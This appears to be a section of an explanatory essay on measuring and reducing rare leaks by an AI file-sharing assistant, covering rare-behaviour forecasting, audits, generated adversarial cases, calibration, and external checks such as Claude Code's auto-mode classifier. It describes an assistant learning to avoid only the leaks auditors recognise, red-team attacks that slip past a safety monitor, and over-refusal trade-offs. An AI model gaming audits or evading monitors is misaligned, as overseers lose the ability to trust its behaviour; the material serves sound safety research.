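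Because the same model grades both the simulated and the real conversations, close agreement between the predicted and measured rates does not show that the grades are right. At 100 leaks per million, 700,000 of the assistant's requests would contain about 70 leaks. If the grader mistook every leak for a completed task, both rates would be zero and the forecast would seem perfect. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, and that some kinds of deception are detectable only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals its intent.

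Outside researchers cannot access private conversations, so the team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In related tests, Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat rarely contains.

A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. To estimate the rate of such rare failures, developers have to oversample dangerous cases and reweight them, or extrapolate from more common failures.

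### Extrapolating from near misses

A response either leaks a record or does not, but the probability of a leak varies continuously from one request to another. A request with a 1 percent chance of a leak will usually pass a single test, yet it shows that the assistant is closer to failure than one with a chance of one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the worst request in a much larger set. They convert each probability, p, into a score:

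score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the highest score rises by about the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it. In an invented example for the assistant, where the score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase, the first two rows come from a test and the rest are forecasts:

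| Riskiest request in | Score | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

The researchers tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the worst request among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the share was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

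Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single step, but there are many other ways to give the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses and looked for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent. Angell and colleagues did not need a fixed sentence for their forecasts on reworded requests, because they used steered models to estimate the probability of any harmful answer.

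In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test of the method of Jones and colleagues. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

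The line can be wrong because the highest scores curve upwards, or because the test set lacks a rare kind of input that users will eventually send. If one in 10,000 requests to the assistant came from a skilled impostor, a test of 1,000 requests would have a 90 percent chance of including none. The forecast could then be accurate for careless mistakes but would leave out the risk from impostors.

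Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can solve this if the common inputs reveal little about the rare ones. They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. Training repeatedly divides a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this method reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

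A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main version of the method blocks adjustments that improve forecasts by raising a risk score, and it greatly reduced both the worst risk and the forecast error. The training still needs examples of the rare inputs and a score that detects the harm, so it could not make the assistant's subtle leaks predictable if the developers had never identified one.

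## How do the four methods compare on the same task?

For the sharing assistant, the four methods require different knowledge and fail in different places.

| Method | Scarcity it addresses | What developers must know | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sensitive learning | Neither; it changes how much each recorded error counts | How harmful each error is, and d | Almost nothing to set up, but more refusals | Unreported leaks still count as completed tasks |
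| Importance weighting | Rarity, if developers draw extra dangerous cases; non-detection, if they weight up the checked ones | The probability of drawing or checking each case | Extra test runs and noisy estimates | Cases with zero probability drop out, and a few finds decide the result |
| Adversarial data generation | Rarity, and non-detection within the invented cases | What a leak looks like, and how to judge one | Computation, skilled attackers, a risk of over-refusal | It leaves out leaks that nobody thinks of, and gives no leak rate |
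| Audit sampling | Non-detection | The audit probabilities, and the share of leaks that auditors recognise | Staff time | It finds few leaks where the risk seems low, and auditors have blind spots |

Only audits provide new information about real leaks that nobody reported. Cost-sensitive learning and weighting make better use of information the developers already have. Generation can produce any number of example leaks, but it doesn't show how often real leaks happen.

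### One objective from four parts

Suppose that the developers again split 10,000 audits per million requests equally between the 10,000 with the highest risk scores, which contain 80 of the 100 leaks, and the rest. They can then train the assistant to maximise

average over real requests of [t − (A / a) × 1,000 × F] − β × average over generated cases of G

- t is the task reward: 1 for a task that looks complete, −1 for a needless refusal and 0 for stopping a leak.
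- a is the probability, fixed in advance, that the developers audit the request.
- A is 1 if they do audit it and 0 if they don't.
- F is 1 if the audit finds a leak and 0 otherwise.
- G is the loss on a generated case, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the assistant takes the right action.
- β determines how much the generated cases count.

An audited leak in the top group, where a is 0.5, loses 2,000 points. Outside that group a is about 1/198, so an audited leak loses 198,000. Auditors find on average 40 leaks in the top group and 0.1 outside it, so the penalties add up to 80,000 + 20,000 = 100,000 points, the true loss from 100 leaks. (Strictly, the formula should use 1,001 instead of 1,000, to cancel the point a leak earns for appearing to complete the task.) The same formula applies to user reports. If auditors check every reported request, a is 1 for those requests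 and the penalty stays at 1,000.

A penalty of 198,000 can destabilise training, so developers may want to cap it. A cap of 20,000 would reduce the average penalty for each leak outside the top group to about 100 points, a tenth of what it should be. These are the leaks that the risk score already underrates.

Forty audited leaks are also too few to teach a network much, which is the reason for G. The generated cases should come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as a request from a colleague and the same request from a look-alike address. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents this way, with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back from the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter right. A loss on such pairs likewise does little to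 encourage the assistant to refuse everything.

The refusal threshold stays outside the objective. A separate risk model scores each request, and the developers calibrate the scores on audited requests. They group these requests by score, weight each request by 1/a, and use the weighted share of leaks in each group as its risk. The assistant refuses whenever the risk exceeds the cost threshold of about 0.1 percent. Auditors must also check refused requests, to avoid selective labels. Calibration near the threshold takes many audits, because at a risk of 0.1 percent, 10,000 audits find only about 10 leaks, and chance alone makes that count uncertain by about a third.

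### Why generated cases should not set the threshold

Calibrating on generated cases would take far fewer resources, but the artificial mix of cases would distort the predicted risks, as it does with rebalanced data. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluated a range of published clinical prediction tasks, advises against routine rebalancing when doctors will act on the probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method that interpolates between known rare cases, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported any measure of calibration.

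If the generated cases changed only the base rate, a formula could correct the resulting miscalibration. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the standard formula works after developers discard common cases but not after SMOTE, because generated cases also change what the rare class looks like. Recalibrating the model afterwards reduced the calibration error by up to 66 percent in Liu's five datasets, but the SMOTE review cites simulations in which recalibration did not always succeed. All this work concerns models of tabular data, but generated emails could easily have the same defect, for example if the generator's impostors write more formally than real ones.

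Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a comparison closer to the assistant's task. In auto mode, a second model checks the coding agent's risky actions before they run. The check missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, but 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With only 52 real actions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second rate is about 9 to 30 percent. The real actions also included deletions and other harms, so the gap is not due only to the difference between real and generated cases. Still, developers who had tuned the check on the generated attempts alone would have expected a miss rate about a third of the one on real actions.

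Some audits must stay out of both training and calibration. A large network can memorise the 40 leaks that auditors found and handle them all correctly on a rerun, even if it leaks as often as before on new requests. The developers therefore need fresh audits of the trained assistant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar test of auto mode's check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check, shared some of its successful attacks and kept others back. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

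### If the generator misses a fifth of the leaks

Now suppose that the 20 leaks outside the top group all involve skilled impostors, and that the generator never produces such a case. The risk model learned from the same generated cases, so it gives these requests low scores. Assume that training eliminates the other 80 leaks.

The loss on generated cases then falls to zero while 20 leaks per million requests remain. The audit penalty for these leaks is correct on average, but there is a 90 percent chance that the audits from a million requests include none of them. In most training runs, the assistant therefore gets no penalty for leaking to impostors, and in about one run in ten it gets a single very large penalty.

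The estimate fails in the same way, since fresh audits will most likely put the number of leaks at 0. If 5,000 audits outside the top group find no leaks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of almost 600 leaks there. Developers would mislead readers by reporting zero instead of that limit. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 leaks, they would need about 138,000 audits outside the top group. Once they found one, they could generate many variations on it.

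Calibration makes the threshold correct for the group as a whole but not for the impostors. Say that 2,000 requests resemble the impostors' and that 1 in 100 of these leads to a leak. The calibrated risk for the 990,000 low-scoring requests is 20 in 990,000, or 0.002 percent, far below the threshold, so the assistant shares the files. For the 2,000 requests, that figure is about 500 times too low. Refusing them all would lose about 4,000 points and save 20,000. But no threshold can separate them from the other 988,000 requests with similar scores, so the risk model needs new information, such as whether the sender's address has appeared before.

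### If auditors recognise half of the leaks they check

Suppose instead that the generator covers every kind of leak, but auditors recognise only half of the leaks they review. Each real leak then carries an average penalty of 500. A policy change that gives up 600 points for each leak it prevents is worthwhile, since each prevented leak saves 1,000, but it appears to lose 100 because the reward counts a saving of only 500. The audit estimate is 50 leaks instead of 100. The calibrated risks are also half the true risks, so the assistant keeps sharing until the true risk reaches 0.2 percent.

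If planted leaks show that auditors recognise half, the developers can correct all three figures by dividing by 0.5 × a instead of a. But as with d, a correct average can hide differences between leaks. If half of the leaks are careless mistakes, which auditors always recognise, and half involve impostors, which auditors never recognise, the corrected estimate of the total is 100, which is right, but the penalty is 2,000 for a careless leak and zero for one involving an impostor.

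Training then makes the audits less reliable. An unrecognised leak keeps its task reward of 1, so the assistant learns to avoid only the leaks that auditors recognise. Once those are gone, auditors find no leaks in fresh audits, and the doubled estimate is zero even though 50 leaks per million remain. Keeping some audits out of training does not expose this failure, because the same auditors check those too. The generated cases might still reduce the remaining leaks, since the developers know the right answer in advance, but the audits could not confirm the reduction.

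### Limits outside the reward

In both examples, some leaks escape the reward entirely. Safeguards that do not depend on it can stop some of them.

One is to block or delay irreversible actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can correct a wrong answer but an agent cannot recall a message it has sent, and that an early irreversible step can limit what the agent can repair later. Such actions may be a small share of an agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. However, Claude made these classifications, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can undo many changes. An office assistant that sends files all day would have a higher share of irreversible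 actions.

The assistant's developers could hold every file for an outside recipient until somebody confirms it. In the earlier example, this would affect 1 percent of requests and cover 90 of the 100 leaks. But people often confirm without reading. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rates, people would stop about 12 of the 90 leaks and the automatic check would stop about 80. The testers may have been less careful than an employee would be, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and the dangerous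 commands were obvious, unlike an impostor's email.

Leaving the decision to the agent is not a good substitute. Liu and colleagues' *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should not. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and held back on 59.1 percent of the others. They were no better at holding back when the action would change something than when the task was only to write a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

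An external check also has to resist persuasion. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore cannot argue that an action is safe, and an attacker's instructions in a web page do not reach the check directly. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

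Fixed rules leave less room for such mistakes. Auto mode's check is designed never to approve actions in a category called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models, it explained that firm rules make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. A rule against sending payroll files to outside addresses would stop an impostor using such an address, however convincing the email, but not one who had taken over a colleague's account. It would also block a legitimate transfer to the company's accountants.

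### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The assistant could also ask a person whenever a request is unlike those it has seen. The earlier result of Plaut and colleagues on avoiding catastrophe relies on this approach. Their algorithm handles each request as follows:

1. It keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and draws one, which proposes an action.
2. It finds the most similar earlier request for which the mentor, a trusted adviser, chose that same action.
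3. If no such request is similar enough, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

It also asks the mentor questions at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. The random questions keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each one can do.

The proof assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class, and that the learner can measure the distance between two requests. It also assumes that applying advice from one request to another at distance D changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, for some constant L. Under these assumptions, after T requests, the learner's risk exceeds the mentor's by an amount at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a request. The number of questions grows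 at most in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

A learner that only avoids catastrophe could still be useless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to environments where some mistakes are permanent and the learner also has to earn rewards. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and the bound on questions improves to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives both bounds for a million requests, with all constants set to 1:

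| Dimensions (n) | Questions, original bound | Questions, later bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 970,000 | 930,000 |

These worst-case limits are only a rough guide, but describing an email probably takes far more than ten numbers. According to the 2025 paper, its bounds fall "only barely" below constant asking when n is large, and the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting from existing data instead of from nothing could greatly reduce the number of questions.

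Measuring similarity is even harder for the assistant. A skilled impostor designs a request to resemble a colleague's, so the algorithm would treat it as familiar and not ask. The theory requires a description of requests that places the two far apart, such as one that includes the history of the sender's address.

Related methods change who takes over and when. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation look risky. Liaw and Plaut consider a learner that has no mentor and can only do nothing when an input is too unfamiliar. Their guarantee is also most meaningful when n is small.

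### Do these safeguards make the assistant useless?

An assistant that asks its users about half of their requests would save them little work. Anthropic makes this objection more generally in Claude's constitution, where it writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe and lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the faults to avoid.

Well-placed limits can make a model safer with little loss of helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 high-stakes tasks with incomplete instructions. The models were told to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks and was almost as helpful as before, apparently because it would have handled many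 of them badly anyway. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell more, from 1.16 to 0.85. The tasks were chosen for their danger, so the experiment does not show how often the same instruction would interrupt ordinary work.

Auto mode's check blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of Anthropic's own use, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task after a block. If a check on the assistant had the same error rates, it would wrongly block about 4,000 of a million requests and stop 83 of the 100 leaks. Even if every wrong block lost 2 points, the check would lose about 8,000 points and save 83,000.

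Whether asking a person is worthwhile depends on who answers. Suppose each question takes 0.1 points of somebody's time and always gets the right answer. With the simple cost matrix, asking is then better than both sharing and refusing when the risk of a leak is between 0.01 and 90 percent. If the person stops only 13.6 percent of the leaks, as the testers did with dangerous commands, that range shrinks to between about 0.07 and 0.10 percent. Asking less often would widen it only slightly, because the testers caught only 17 percent even early in a session. To widen it much, the question would have to go to someone who investigates, for example by phoning the colleague named in the email.
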